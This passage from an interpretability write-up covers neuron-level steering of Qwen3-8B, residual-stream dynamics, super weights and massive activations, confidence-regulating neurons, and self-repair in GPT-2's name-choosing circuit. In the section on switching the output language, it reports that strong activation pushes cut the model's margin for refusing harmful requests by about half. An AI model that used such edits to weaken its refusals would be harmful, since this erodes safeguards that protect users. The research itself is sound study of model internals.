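Write x for the stream at one token and p for the vector that the push adds, which is a multiple of the neuron's writing vector w. A later neuron or head with reading vector r then takes in

r·(x + p) = r·x + r·p

If r has length one, the shift r·p is the length of the push times the overlap between the directions of r and p. The stream in Qwen3-8B has 4,096 dimensions, so two random directions typically overlap by about 1/64. A push in layer 7 (counting from 0) has 28 layers above it, which contain 344,064 neurons. If their gate vectors were random, about 900 would overlap with w by more than 3/64. Trained vectors aren't random, so some will overlap far more.

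Normalisation adds a second effect, because every layer reads a copy of the stream rescaled to the same length, which is 64 in this model if we ignore the learned weights. Suppose we add p to the stream x, where p is at right angles to x and α times as long. The sum is √(1 + α²) times as long as x, so in the rescaled copy, everything that was in the stream before shrinks to 1/√(1 + α²) of its former size, or about 71 per cent if α is 1.

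The push then makes up 45 of the 64 units. If a later neuron's reading vector is unrelated to w, the two overlap by about 1/64, and the push shifts the neuron's input by about 0.7. This is a large shift, because such a neuron's ordinary input from an unrelated stream is about 1. If the overlap with w is 0.3, the input shifts by about 14.

| Length of the push relative to the stream | Everything else shrinks to | Typical shift in an unrelated neuron's input |
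|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.995% | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 89% | 0.45 |
| 0.75 | 80% | 0.60 |
| 1 | 71% | 0.71 |
| 1.25 | 62% | 0.78 |

A small push therefore affects mainly the parts whose reading vectors match it. A push as long as the stream affects nearly every neuron above it, and also weakens whatever those neurons would otherwise have read. (A few neurons affect the output mainly through this rescaling, even in ordinary use.)

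The shifted neurons and heads then write different vectors to the stream, and the layers above them read those too:

change in the final stream = p + the changes in what all later parts write

The first term is the direct effect of the push and the second is the indirect effect. A change can either bypass a layer along the stream or pass through it, so there are 2²⁸, or about 268 million, routes to the top through 28 layers. Attention heads also carry changes to later tokens. Researchers can measure the combined effect of all these routes, though there are too many to follow one by one.

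### Whether the change grows or fades

In *Chaos in reason* (2026), a small change to one token's vector grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed about the same size through the middle of the model and shrank in the last layers. The size of the change at each layer was almost exactly proportional to its initial size. For small changes, each layer therefore acts like a matrix that multiplies the change, and the product of these matrices gives the effect of all the layers together.

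Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, did this for Llama 3.1 8B and two other open models. The product of the matrices stretches a change along some directions much more than others. To count the directions that matter, they used the effective rank:

effective rank = e^(−Σ s_i log s_i)

Here s_i is the square of the stretch along direction i, divided by the sum of all the squares. If ten directions are stretched equally and the rest vanish, the effective rank is 10. The effective rank was 6.7 for the whole of Llama, whose stream has 4,096 dimensions, and about 436 for its last layer alone. The bottleneck is mostly a result of training. In OLMo 3 7B, the effective rank of the whole stack fell from about 326 with random initial weights to about 42 at the end of training.

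An effective rank of about 7 suggests that small changes made near the bottom of the model end up mostly along the same few directions at the top. Two pushes of equal length can therefore have very different effects, depending on how much of each lies along a direction that the layers amplify. Fernando and Guitchounts draw the stronger conclusion that only about seven directions "survive end-to-end", but the measure doesn't quite support this, because the effective rank would still be about 7 if the layers stretched seven directions a thousandfold and left the other 4,089 unchanged.

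They also compared the main directions that each layer writes with the main directions that the next layer reads. The two sets matched about as well as random directions would. A neuron's output is therefore not specific to the next layer, which fits the idea that all later layers share one stream.

The stream itself also gets longer with depth, as *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) found across several models. If a layer adds f to x, then

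‖x + f‖² = ‖x‖² + 2 x·f + ‖f‖²

If every layer adds a vector at right angles to the stream and 0.4 times its length, the stream grows by about 8 per cent per layer, and eightfold over 28 layers. A push as long as the stream in layer 7 would then be an eighth as long as the stream at the top, so most of its influence on the answer would have to come through its effect on what the layers in between add. A push of fixed length is also smaller relative to the stream when it is made in a later layer.

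### 884,736 pushes

The Neuron Persona Library corrects for this growth by scaling each push to the layer where it is made. After layer L, it adds a multiple of the neuron's writing vector:

h_L becomes h_L ± α r_L w/‖w‖

The number r_L is the median length of the stream vectors after that layer, taken over all the prompt's tokens except the first. Dividing w by its length makes all pushes in a layer the same size, even if some neurons normally write much longer vectors than others.

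Each neuron was pushed once up and once down, for a total of 884,736 pushes. Each push started at α = 1.25. If the reply was incoherent, α was lowered to 1, then 0.75, then 0.5, and the coherent reply from the strongest push was kept. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from Anthropic, sorted the replies into categories and rated how coherent and how weird they were. In 34,220 replies, just under 4 per cent, Qwen3-8B described itself as someone or something other than an AI. Another 35,074 were off topic.

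The model gave 1,891,603 replies, including repeat attempts. Each push could be repeated at most three times, so at least 38 per cent of the pushes must have made the model incoherent at full strength. The table above suggests this would happen, because a push of that size reduces everything else in the stream to 62 per cent.

For each neuron, the rule for choosing a strength keeps the strongest push that leaves the model coherent. This makes strange replies easier to find but harder to compare, because the chosen strength differs from neuron to neuron. One neuron may be classed as a persona at α = 0.5 and another as normal at α = 1.25. The count of 34,220 replies is therefore not an estimate of how many neurons would change the model's identity at any one strength.

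Strong pushes also make the answers unstable. About a third of the replies changed when the same prompt ran in a batch with different prompts. Batching can slightly change how a computer rounds numbers. The model always picked the highest-scoring token, so when two tokens were nearly tied, a tiny difference could change one word and then everything after it. The Neuron Persona Library reran 580 clear personas in three batch layouts, and 536 of them (92 per cent) reappeared. This suggests that most clear personas are stable, but it doesn't provide a rate for the rest of the 34,220. No person has checked the labels, and all the replies answer a single question.

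The experiment also needs a comparison with random directions. At these strengths, a push shifts the input of nearly every later neuron, so some random vectors of the same length would probably produce personas too. Until that rate is measured, we can't tell how much of the 4 per cent depends on using the vectors that neurons write.

### What a push reveals about a neuron

Pushing neuron 271 in layer 7 adds its writing vector w to the stream whether or not anything in the prompt would have activated the neuron. The push doesn't use the neuron's reading vectors, and replacing them with random ones would barely change the pushed model's reply. The experiment therefore tests what later layers do with w. The neuron's normal role also depends on when it writes w and how much, so this result isn't enough to call it a smallpox neuron.

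The amount is very different here. By the end of layer 7, 98,304 neurons could have written to the stream, along with the attention heads. If only the neurons wrote, and their vectors had equal lengths and unrelated directions, each vector would be about 1/314 as long as their sum. Real neurons write vectors of very unequal lengths, and a strongly active one contributes much more than this. Still, few will ever write a vector longer than the sum of everything else in the stream.

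The push may also have the wrong sign. Neuron 2760 in Llama, which promotes "John", writes −w and almost never much of +w, so pushing a neuron like this upwards tests something it hardly does in practice.

A strong push can have a different effect from a weak one, rather than more of the same effect. For example, Hewitt's artificial vector steers towards a different task at each of four strengths. Vectors that the model itself uses might behave more simply, but Hewitt rejects a similar defence of other steering vectors because nobody has given a good definition of a "natural" vector. Hewitt instead recommends testing each intervention's effects directly.

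In *Who does Talkie say it is when you change one neuron?*, Benjamin Breen ran a smaller version of the experiment on Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on text from before 1931. Breen credits the Qwen library to Joshua Fonseca Rivera. The first pass pushed 400 randomly chosen neurons, ten in each layer, and later passes concentrated on promising layers. Breen makes some of the same points, warning that strong pushes can take a model outside the range of activations that occur naturally, and that the label on a reply "does not establish a neuron's function". A count of personas also needs a baseline, because Talkie often answers as a person of its time without any push, so a reply from a historical character may have nothing to do with the neuron.

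The replies are still informative about the writing vectors. "Who are you?" calls for an answer of the form "I am a …", and a concept that dominates the stream is likely to fill the blank. In that case the reply crudely decodes w, and the neuron need not be related to the model's identity. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which makes this reading more plausible.

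One could test whether neuron 271 is involved with smallpox in ordinary use by looking at the texts that activate it, decoding w with the J-lens, and ablating the neuron on prompts about disease. Ablating it on "Who are you?" would be a weak test because the neuron may be inactive on that question. Setting it to zero would then change nothing, even though pushing it makes the model answer that it is a virus.

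### Arithmetic and poetry

Amplifying neurons that are already active is closer to how the model normally uses them. In *Selective Neuron Amplification*, Akhtar, Pahwa and Arora (2026) tried this on two small versions of GPT-2 to improve their performance on tasks such as addition. They multiplied the activations of neurons that were more active on a task's prompts than on neutral text. A neuron's reading vectors still matter with this method, because multiplying an activation of zero leaves it at zero.

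GPT-2 Medium, the larger of the two models, has 24 layers, numbered from 0. The best layer for intervening was layer 8 for arithmetic and layer 21 for poetry. When Akhtar and colleagues multiplied 15 arithmetic neurons in layer 8 by 2.5, the model's poetry fluency score fell by 8 to 12 percentage points. Amplifying the poetry neurons in layer 21 made no meaningful difference to arithmetic.

They explain the asymmetry by the order of the layers. Layer 8 has 15 layers above it, with 61,440 neurons that can read the change, including the poetry neurons in layer 21. Layer 21 has only two layers above it, and layer 8 has done its part of the arithmetic by the time layer 21 runs. An edit in layer 21 can't directly affect layer 8 at later tokens, because attention heads in each layer read only what lower layers have written. It can affect layer 8 only by changing the words the model writes, which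 the model then reads as input.

This explains why the late edit left the calculation in layer 8 intact, but an intact calculation doesn't guarantee a correct answer. The result still has to pass through layer 21 to the output, and a vector added there could have favoured the wrong number. Perhaps the poetry neurons write little that affects numbers, or they are nearly inactive on arithmetic prompts, so multiplying their activations by 2.5 adds almost nothing. Measuring these activations on both kinds of prompt would help decide between the explanations.

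There are also reasons to doubt the size of the effect on poetry. In their main tests, Akhtar and colleagues used factors of at most 2.4, above which they say the risk of destabilising the model increases. The poetry test used 2.5, so some of the damage may be what any strong edit in layer 8 would cause. They also write that the layer 8 intervention has almost no effect on poetry, which is hard to reconcile with a loss of 8 to 12 points unless they mean only improvements.

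The edit helped arithmetic only slightly in absolute terms. Without it, the models gave the right answer a probability between 0.003 and 0.026. The largest relative gain on any task where the models had low confidence was 70.3 per cent, and even that would raise 0.026 to only about 0.044.

### Switching the output language

The language a model writes in affects every word, so one might expect to find neurons that control it. Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, looked for them in Qwen3-4B, a smaller relative of Qwen3-8B. They began with a direction d, the average unembedding row of five common Chinese characters minus that of five common English words. Adding d to the final stream raises the Chinese logits and lowers the English ones. They then scored each neuron by

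score = (d·w) × (activation on a Chinese prompt − activation on an English prompt)

A neuron scores highly if it responds to the language of the prompt and also writes along d. The top 50 were all in layers 32 to 35, the last four. Setting them to zero did not change the output language, and neither did ablating up to 200 neurons. The same was true in Qwen2.5-3B in both directions, English to Chinese and Chinese to English.

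Adding d itself to the stream worked much better. Liu and colleagues added a multiple of d at the last token, at one chosen layer, at every step of the answer. At layer 20, this changed the output from English to Chinese on 99.1 per cent of 580 prompts. A reply counted as a success only if it was fluent and factually correct and contained more than ten Chinese characters. In Qwen2.5-3B, the method worked on 99.0 per cent of the prompts.

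They conclude that attention heads across the model select the language, and that the neurons they found mostly respond to it. This is plausible, but the ablations rule out only the neurons they tested. Language may depend on many more than 200 neurons, or other parts of the model may make up for the ablated ones. The neurons they ablated were also all near the output, where it may have been too late to change the language.

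The injections give some support to that last explanation. Adding d worked at layers 9 to 22, wrecked the output at layers 0 to 5, and had no effect from layer 24 onwards. Liu and colleagues take this to mean that the language is fixed by layer 24. But they added the same multiple of d at every layer, and if the stream in Qwen3-4B grows with depth as it does in other models, the push was weaker relative to the stream in later layers. Scaling the push to the length of the stream, as the Neuron Persona Library does, would show whether a stronger push can still switch the language in the late layers.

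The direction d also differs from the concept of Chinese, because it comes from ordinary words and characters in the two languages. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" in Claude's J-space didn't stop the model from writing Spanish, but that swap changed the name of a language.

The method switched the language in only 3 of the 19 models tested, and adding the corresponding directions for mathematics, code and factual recall had no effect. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model must have had bilingual training and that its last MLP layer must contribute a moderate share of the signal, but they drew these conditions from the same models. The method also failed on the Llama models they tried, but Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026) shifted the default language of Llama-3 8B from English to Hindi or Spanish by steering sets of learned features in the lower and middle layers. They argue that editing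 raw neurons is unreliable because one neuron can respond to language, topic and style at once.

Where adding d switched the language of the replies, it also changed how strongly the model favours refusing harmful requests. Switching began abruptly at a strength of about 30 and levelled off above 40. Up to 30, the push increased the margin by which the model favours refusal, but at 50 it cut that margin by about half. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the push spreading through the later layers, where the model computes refusals.

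### Steering with a neuron's writing vector

Adding d didn't require knowing which parts of the model normally select the language. A neuron's writing vector can serve as a steering vector in the same way. In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap used a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons in open models, based on the passages that activate each neuron most, its automatic description and the words that the J-lens finds in its writing vector. The chosen neurons' writing vectors steered the models' behaviour about as well as methods that require training.

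This is better evidence about writing vectors than the personas are, because the researchers chose each neuron for its expected effect before they steered with it. In the Neuron Persona Library, the label is based on the reply, so it always matches. But the comparison with trained methods depends on which methods the researchers used. Hewitt points out that vectors optimised by gradient descent steer better, and damage the text's quality less, than vectors made by averaging activations.

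Shone and Dunlap also used neurons as detectors, a use that depends on the neurons' reading vectors. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A neuron can therefore supply a good steering vector even if its activation is an imperfect guide to when to apply it.

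## Single neurons and weights whose removal affects the whole model

The pushes on Qwen3-8B added far more to the residual stream than a neuron normally does. For a few parts of a language model, a tiny change is enough to affect the whole model. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one of the roughly seven billion weights of Llama-7B, an open model from Meta, to zero, and the model could no longer write coherent text. They call such a weight a super weight.

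### One weight in seven billion

The super weight of Llama-7B is in layer 2, counting from 0. It is one of the 4,096 entries in the writing vector of neuron 7003, and it determines how much that neuron adds to coordinate 3968 of the stream. Yu and colleagues compared removing it with removing the 7,000 largest other weights, some of which are larger than the super weight.

| Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tests | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
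|---|---|---|
| Intact | 70.1% | 5.7 |
| Without 7,000 other large weights | 69.2% | 6.1 |
| Without the super weight | 35.1% | 1,211 |

Guessing would score about 30 per cent on these tests. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so its inverse is the typical probability of the correct next token. Removing the super weight reduced that probability from about 18 per cent to 0.08 per cent. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4 per cent. Without the super weight, its most likely next token was "the", at 9.0 per cent. Across 500 prompts, the removal made commas about ten times as likely and full stops about five times as likely.

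Making the weight larger does little. The best scaling factor raised average accuracy from 70.1 to 70.5 per cent.

### From the weight to a huge activation

The super weight is unusually large, and it multiplies the activation of neuron 7003. When that activation is also unusually large, their product exceeds every other value in the stream. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) had already described such values in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, but had not traced them to single weights. In Llama 2 7B, the largest activation was about 2,600, while the median magnitude was 0.2. They found at most four massive activations at a time, in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

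The two studies' results agree closely. Yu and colleagues' super weight for Llama 2 7B writes to coordinate 2533, and their super weight for the 13-billion-parameter version writes to coordinate 4743, which is also on Sun and Chen's list for that model. In Llama-7B, removing the super weight shrank the massive activation by 75 per cent.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, explain how one layer can produce such a large number. In the gated neurons responsible, the reading vectors g and u point along nearly the same line, and g·x is large enough that SiLU hardly changes it. The activation, SiLU(g·x)(u·x), is then roughly

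a ≈ (g·x)(u·x) ≈ c (g·x)²

where c is a constant. A token that matches the reading vector ten times as well as another gets an activation a hundred times as large.

The first token closely matches the direction these neurons read because it can attend only to itself. Attention in the early layers therefore applies the same linear map to it on every prompt, which turns its vector towards that direction. In Qwen3-8B, 99.93 per cent of the tokens in the vocabulary produce a massive activation when placed first. The activation appears in the MLP of the seventh layer, and two late MLP layers cancel it before the output by writing large values of the opposite sign. This activation is presumably why the Neuron Persona Library left out the first token when it measured the length of the residual stream vectors.

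### Why later layers depend on it

Normalisation makes the first token's vector nearly the same on every prompt. In Llama 2 7B, the token's two massive activations average about 2,557 and −1,507. Before applying its learned weights, normalisation rescales the vector to length 64, which reduces these activations to about 55 and −32 and an ordinary entry of 0.2 to about 0.004. Later layers therefore receive almost no information about the token itself.

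Attention heads use this constant vector. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so a head with nothing to copy still has to attend somewhere. Many heads attend to the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that what heads copy from tokens with massive activations is nearly identical across positions and prompts, so it acts much like a fixed bias term added to the stream.

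They tested this by editing the four massive activations in Llama 2 7B at the layer where they first appear. Setting them to zero lowered average accuracy from 68.95 to 36.75 per cent and made perplexity too large to compute. Setting them to their average values left accuracy at 68.94 per cent. Zeroing the same number of median-sized activations caused no drop. The massive activations thus carry almost no information about the text, but the later layers were trained with these values present. A researcher who only set them to zero might wrongly conclude that these four activations store most of the model's knowledge.

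The massive activation doesn't explain all the damage from removing a super weight. When Yu and colleagues removed the weight but restored the activation, average accuracy rose from 35.1 to 50.1 per cent, recovering about 42 per cent of the loss. That share may be too high, because two of the seven scores in the restored condition match the intact model's exactly, which looks like a copying error. The other five recover only about 31 per cent of their loss. The weight may also matter at other tokens, since the neuron writes to the same coordinate there.

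They also found that attention sinks remained after they removed the super weight. This could be because even a quarter of a massive activation can dominate the rescaled vector.

### Super weights in newer models

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the collapse in five models. In Llama-3-8B, zeroing three weights reduced accuracy on a four-choice science test from 80.8 to 25.1 per cent, the level expected from guessing. In five other models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B, zeroing two weights had no measurable effect, so they concluded that the phenomenon isn't universal.

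That conclusion doesn't follow from the experiment. In the five models without an effect, the experiment targeted the largest weights, whereas Yu and colleagues locate super weights by looking for a spike in both the input and output of the same MLP matrix. Removing 7,000 large weights from Llama-7B also did little harm, even though that model has a super weight. The newer models may have super weights that this search missed.

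The training experiments are more informative for someone who wants to edit such weights. Training only the 4,096 top-ranked candidate weights in OLMo-1B cut accuracy from 60.7 to 26.3 per cent. Training 4,096 random weights in the same kind of matrix instead raised it to 64.2 per cent, but this control was run only once.

Mixture-of-experts models seem less vulnerable. In a company blog post, *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) searched several of them for activation spikes and zeroed the candidate weights. Only Qwen3-MoE became incoherent. Its super weights are in three experts that *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* had already identified as essential. The edit also reduced this model's attention to the first token, unlike in Llama-7B. The other models still had activation spikes after the edit, so the spikes may originate elsewhere.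 Wesel suspects that spreading tokens evenly across experts usually keeps any one weight from becoming essential, and that Qwen3 enforces this less strictly, but has not tested the idea.

### Why training produces massive activations

Chance in training determines which coordinates become the largest. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) compared three copies of Pythia-410m, a small open model, that differed only in their random seed. The copies had none of their three largest coordinates in common. In the copy studied in detail, the eventual top three had settled by about training step 4,000 of 143,000.

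The size depends largely on weight decay, a rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. In their experiments, the peak size was roughly proportional to one over the square root of the decay rate, so cutting the rate to a quarter would roughly double the peak. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found the same pattern in a 7-billion-parameter model. Without weight decay, its largest activation rose from 3,818 to 12,275, and its perplexity got slightly worse.

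One explanation for the large values is that they limit the gradients, which determine how each weight changes during training. Many later tokens attend to the first one, so their gradients add up there. Normalisation divides the gradient by the length of the stream vector, so a long vector keeps it small. When McClendon and colleagues removed large coordinates one at a time, the gradient rose about as much as the vector's length fell. They also suggest that the optimiser, Adam, contributes because it scales updates separately for each weight, which gives single coordinates a special role. They cite a 1.4-billion-parameter model that other researchers trained with a different optimiser and that lacks the usual outliers.

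Changes to the architecture can prevent massive activations too. Sun, Chen and colleagues gave each attention head in a small GPT-2 model an extra learned key and value to use as a default. The model performed as well as before and developed no massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with other changes:

| Design | Perplexity | Attention-sink score | Largest activation |
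|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation of each layer's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Normalisation replaced by a bounded function of each coordinate | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| A gate on each head, computed from the stream | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |

The second and third designs keep the attention sinks but lose most of the massive activation, so heads can have a default without a massive activation. A gate can switch a head off, so the head hardly needs a default. None of these designs made the model worse at predicting text. A transformer can therefore work without massive activations, unless it has already learned to rely on them.

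### Neurons that regulate confidence

Some neurons have a milder effect on nearly every prediction. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied neurons in the last MLP layer whose writing vectors are long but barely change any word's score directly. Researchers call them entropy neurons because entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over candidate words.

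These neurons write in directions that the output layer hardly reads. In GPT-2 Small, the stream has 768 dimensions, and the unembedding matrix W_U shrinks about a dozen directions almost to zero. If w lies along those directions, W_U w is close to zero. But adding a·w still lengthens the stream vector, and the final normalisation divides by that length:

logits ∝ W_U (x + a w) / ‖x + a w‖ ≈ W_U x / ‖x + a w‖

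All the scores shrink by the same factor. If three words have scores of 4, 2 and 0, softmax gives them probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Halving the scores to 2, 1 and 0 changes the probabilities to 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The ranking stays the same, but the probability is spread more evenly. To halve the scores, a neuron writing at right angles to the stream would have to add a vector about 1.7 times as long as the stream. A vector half as long as the stream would lower the top probability only to 0.84.

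The usual measure of a neuron's direct effect treats the normalisation factor as fixed, so entropy neurons appear to do almost nothing. Stolfo and colleagues therefore set each neuron to its average activation twice, once letting the factor change and once holding it constant. The two results differed substantially for six entropy neurons, but did not differ significantly for 100 random neurons. For some of the entropy neurons, the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total.

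Neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 Small is one of the strongest of these neurons. It slightly raises the loss when the model is right and prevents large losses when the model is confidently wrong. In one text, the model incorrectly predicted with high confidence that "otherapy" would follow "Mes", and the neuron reduced the loss.

It also limits the model's confidence on repeated text. The researchers gave the model the same 100 tokens twice in a row, so that induction heads could predict the second copy from the first. When they capped the neuron's activation in the second copy at its average in the first, entropy fell by up to 70 per cent. They then forced an induction head in layer 5 to attend only to the first token, where idle heads usually attend, and the neuron became much less active. Doing the same to two more induction heads brought its activation close to the level in the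 first copy. The neuron evidently responds to the induction circuit and limits the confidence that circuit produces.

Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in models of up to 7 billion parameters, including Llama 2 7B. They also found neurons that regulate confidence directly, by moving the word scores towards or away from each word's overall frequency.

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) supports this mechanism. It reports that ablating the top three such neurons in GPT-2 Medium changed entropy far more than loss. Versions of the model without layer normalisation are overconfident, as expected if these neurons can no longer work. But when the ablation made the entropies match, a 2 per cent difference in loss remained, so something else also contributes to that difference.

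*Context Copying Modulation* (2025) identifies entropy neurons in Llama-3-8B, but their writing vectors are shorter than those of other neurons, whereas in GPT-2 they are longer. A search for long vectors would miss them. This limits *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025), which first selected neurons with long vectors. It found largely the same entropy neurons before and after a model was trained as an assistant, and concludes that these neurons can't explain why such training changes a model's confidence. Entropy neurons also relate only to token probabilities, and a model that writes "I am 90 per cent sure" may compute that number in another way.

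### The ordinary neuron

Removing an ordinary weight or neuron usually has too small an effect to measure. Removing the 7,000 large weights in Llama-7B together raised perplexity by about 7 per cent. When Subramanian and colleagues zeroed two large weights in five newer models, perplexity changed by less than 0.2 per cent. Liu and colleagues ablated 200 neurons in Qwen3-4B without changing its output language.

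A neuron can be useful even if its average effect is small. If a neuron is active on one token in 10,000, and removing it raises the loss on that token by 1, the probability of the correct token falls by almost two thirds, but average loss rises by only 0.0001. That change would be too small to detect in a test on general text, but someone who asked the model about the neuron's subject might notice it at once.

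## Removing parts of the circuit that picks out a name

Removing a part of a model can also have little effect because later parts make up for the loss. Researchers call this self-repair. They first noticed it in GPT-2 Small, in the circuit that chooses the next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced this circuit in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Across 100,000 similar sentences, the model preferred the right name to the repeated one 99.3 per cent of the time. The researchers measured its performance by the margin, which is the logit of the right name ("Mary") minus the logit of the repeated one ("John"). The average margin was 3.56.

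This task can be solved by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice and outputting the other. According to Wang and colleagues, GPT-2 Small does roughly this with 26 of its 144 attention heads.

### Tracing the circuit with path patching

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, looking at each step for the earlier heads that supplied the input. To do this, they introduced path patching, which changes what one head (the sender) contributes to one chosen receiver and leaves the sender's other direct effects unchanged.

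The method needs a second sentence with the same wording but three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to", which has no single right answer. The researchers first run the model on both sentences and store every head's output. They then rerun the original sentence with all heads' outputs fixed at their original values, except the sender's, which they take from the second sentence. This gives the input the receiver would have had if only the sender had changed. In a final run on the original sentence, they give the receiver that input and recompute everything after it.

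Fixing the other heads blocks any route from sender to receiver that passes through a third head. If the margin falls in the final run, the receiver was using something the sender wrote.

With the output as the receiver, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 raised the margin most. (The first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from 0.) At the last token, "to", these heads attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it, so Wang and colleagues call them name movers. Heads 10.7 and 11.10, the negative name movers, also attend to "Mary" but write in the opposite direction, which lowers the margin.

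The next receivers were the name movers' queries, which determine where the name movers attend. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 affected these queries. When Wang and colleagues patched them, the name movers attended more to the first "John". The researchers call the four heads S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, John.

These heads write two signals, one for the name to avoid and one for its position. To separate the two, the researchers patched in the heads' outputs from sentences with different names or a different word order. The resulting margins fit a simple formula:

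margin ≈ 2.31 p + 0.99 t

Here p is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for a reversed one. The name signal t takes the same values, or 0 if the name is random. Position affects the margin more than twice as much as the name does. With both signals reversed, the formula gives a margin of −3.30 and the measured margin was −3.16, so the model favoured "John" almost as strongly as it had favoured "Mary".

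The S-inhibition heads get the position from heads at the second "John". Some of these attend directly to the first "John", and others are induction heads, which use previous-token heads to attend to the word after the first "John". Altering the position signal in these heads lowered the margin at least 88 per cent as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Changing the repeated name but not its position had less than 8 per cent of that effect.

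| Group | Heads | Writes at | What it writes | What reads it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | "went" | The token before this one is "John" | Keys of the induction heads |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | second "John" | Position of the first "John" | Values of the S-inhibition heads |
| Induction | 4 | second "John" | Position of the first "John", and that the name is a repeat | Values of the S-inhibition heads |
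| S-inhibition | 4 | "to" | The name and position to avoid | Queries of the name movers |
| Name mover | 3 | "to" | "Mary" | Output, and later heads |
| Negative name mover | 2 | "to" | The opposite of "Mary" | Output |
| Backup name mover | 8 | "to" | Little, unless the name movers are off | Output |

The account also predicts that mentioning Mary twice will cause errors, because the circuit is supposed to detect repeated names. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model wrongly gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" 23 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent when the added sentence mentioned John instead. However, the map leaves out the MLP layers, and the model fails at the task without them.

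### Removing the name movers

When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the three name movers with averages from sentences about unrelated names, the margin fell by only 5 per cent, even though these heads have the largest positive direct effects on the margin of any in the model.

Path patching on the damaged model showed that eight heads which had contributed little before now supplied much of the margin. Four of these backup name movers behave much like the originals, while the other four have more varied attention patterns. Neither of the negative name movers lowered the margin as much as before, and one of them, head 10.7, began to raise it.

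Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Conditional Co-Ablation* and got a somewhat larger effect, a change of 0.28 in a margin of 2.57, or 11 per cent. Removing the eight backup heads as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. If the heads worked independently, the combined damage would equal that sum.

Gong and colleagues also show that no measurement of single heads in the intact model can reliably find such backups, because a completely idle backup looks the same as an irrelevant head. They therefore ablate each head with and without the name movers present, and rank heads by how much larger the effect is without them. Given one of the eight known backups and one other head, this method ranks the backup higher 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that uses only the intact model. When they instead removed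 other sets of three heads, causing similar damage, the figure fell to about 40 per cent, so the backups evidently respond to the loss of the name movers in particular rather than to damage in general.

Deleting the three heads that contribute most would therefore do little to stop GPT-2 Small from completing these sentences. Changing the output of the four S-inhibition heads reversed the answer, because the name movers still copied a name but attended to the wrong one.

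### The same effect in a larger model

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one whole attention layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. One later attention layer then typically contributed more to the original answer. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the most likely word, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, the two changes together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit.

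Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads result from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. But the Chinchilla model also self-repairs, and DeepMind trained it without dropout, so self-repair can't depend on dropout in general.

### Suppressors that fall silent

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, explain the change in the negative name movers. They found that head 10.7 does much the same thing throughout ordinary web text. If earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, the head attends back to that word and lowers its logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict "love" again, and lowering its logit makes "war" more likely. When the researchers removed everything the head does except this, 76.9 per cent of its effect on the model's predictions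 remained.

In the Mary sentence, the name movers write "Mary" to the stream at the last token. The query of head 10.7 then matches the earlier "Mary", so the head attends there and suppresses the prediction of "Mary". Without the name movers, the match is weaker and the head suppresses "Mary" less. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39 per cent of the repair by later heads to the two negative name movers.

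As a simplified example, suppose one copying head adds 3 to the margin, a suppressor subtracts 1 in response, and the rest of the model adds 1.

| Contribution to the margin | Intact | Copying head removed | Copying head removed, suppressor held at −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying head | +3 | 0 | 0 |
| Suppressor | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Everything else | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Total | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The head adds 3 to the margin directly, but its presence also causes the suppressor to subtract 1. Removing the head therefore lowers the margin by 2, which is a fair measure of what the head adds overall.

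Backup heads create a more serious problem. Suppose another head adds 0 to the margin in the intact model but 1.5 once the copying head is gone. Removing the copying head then lowers the margin by only 0.5. An analyst who ranks heads by ablating them one at a time would underrate the copying head and miss the backup, since removing the backup alone changes nothing.

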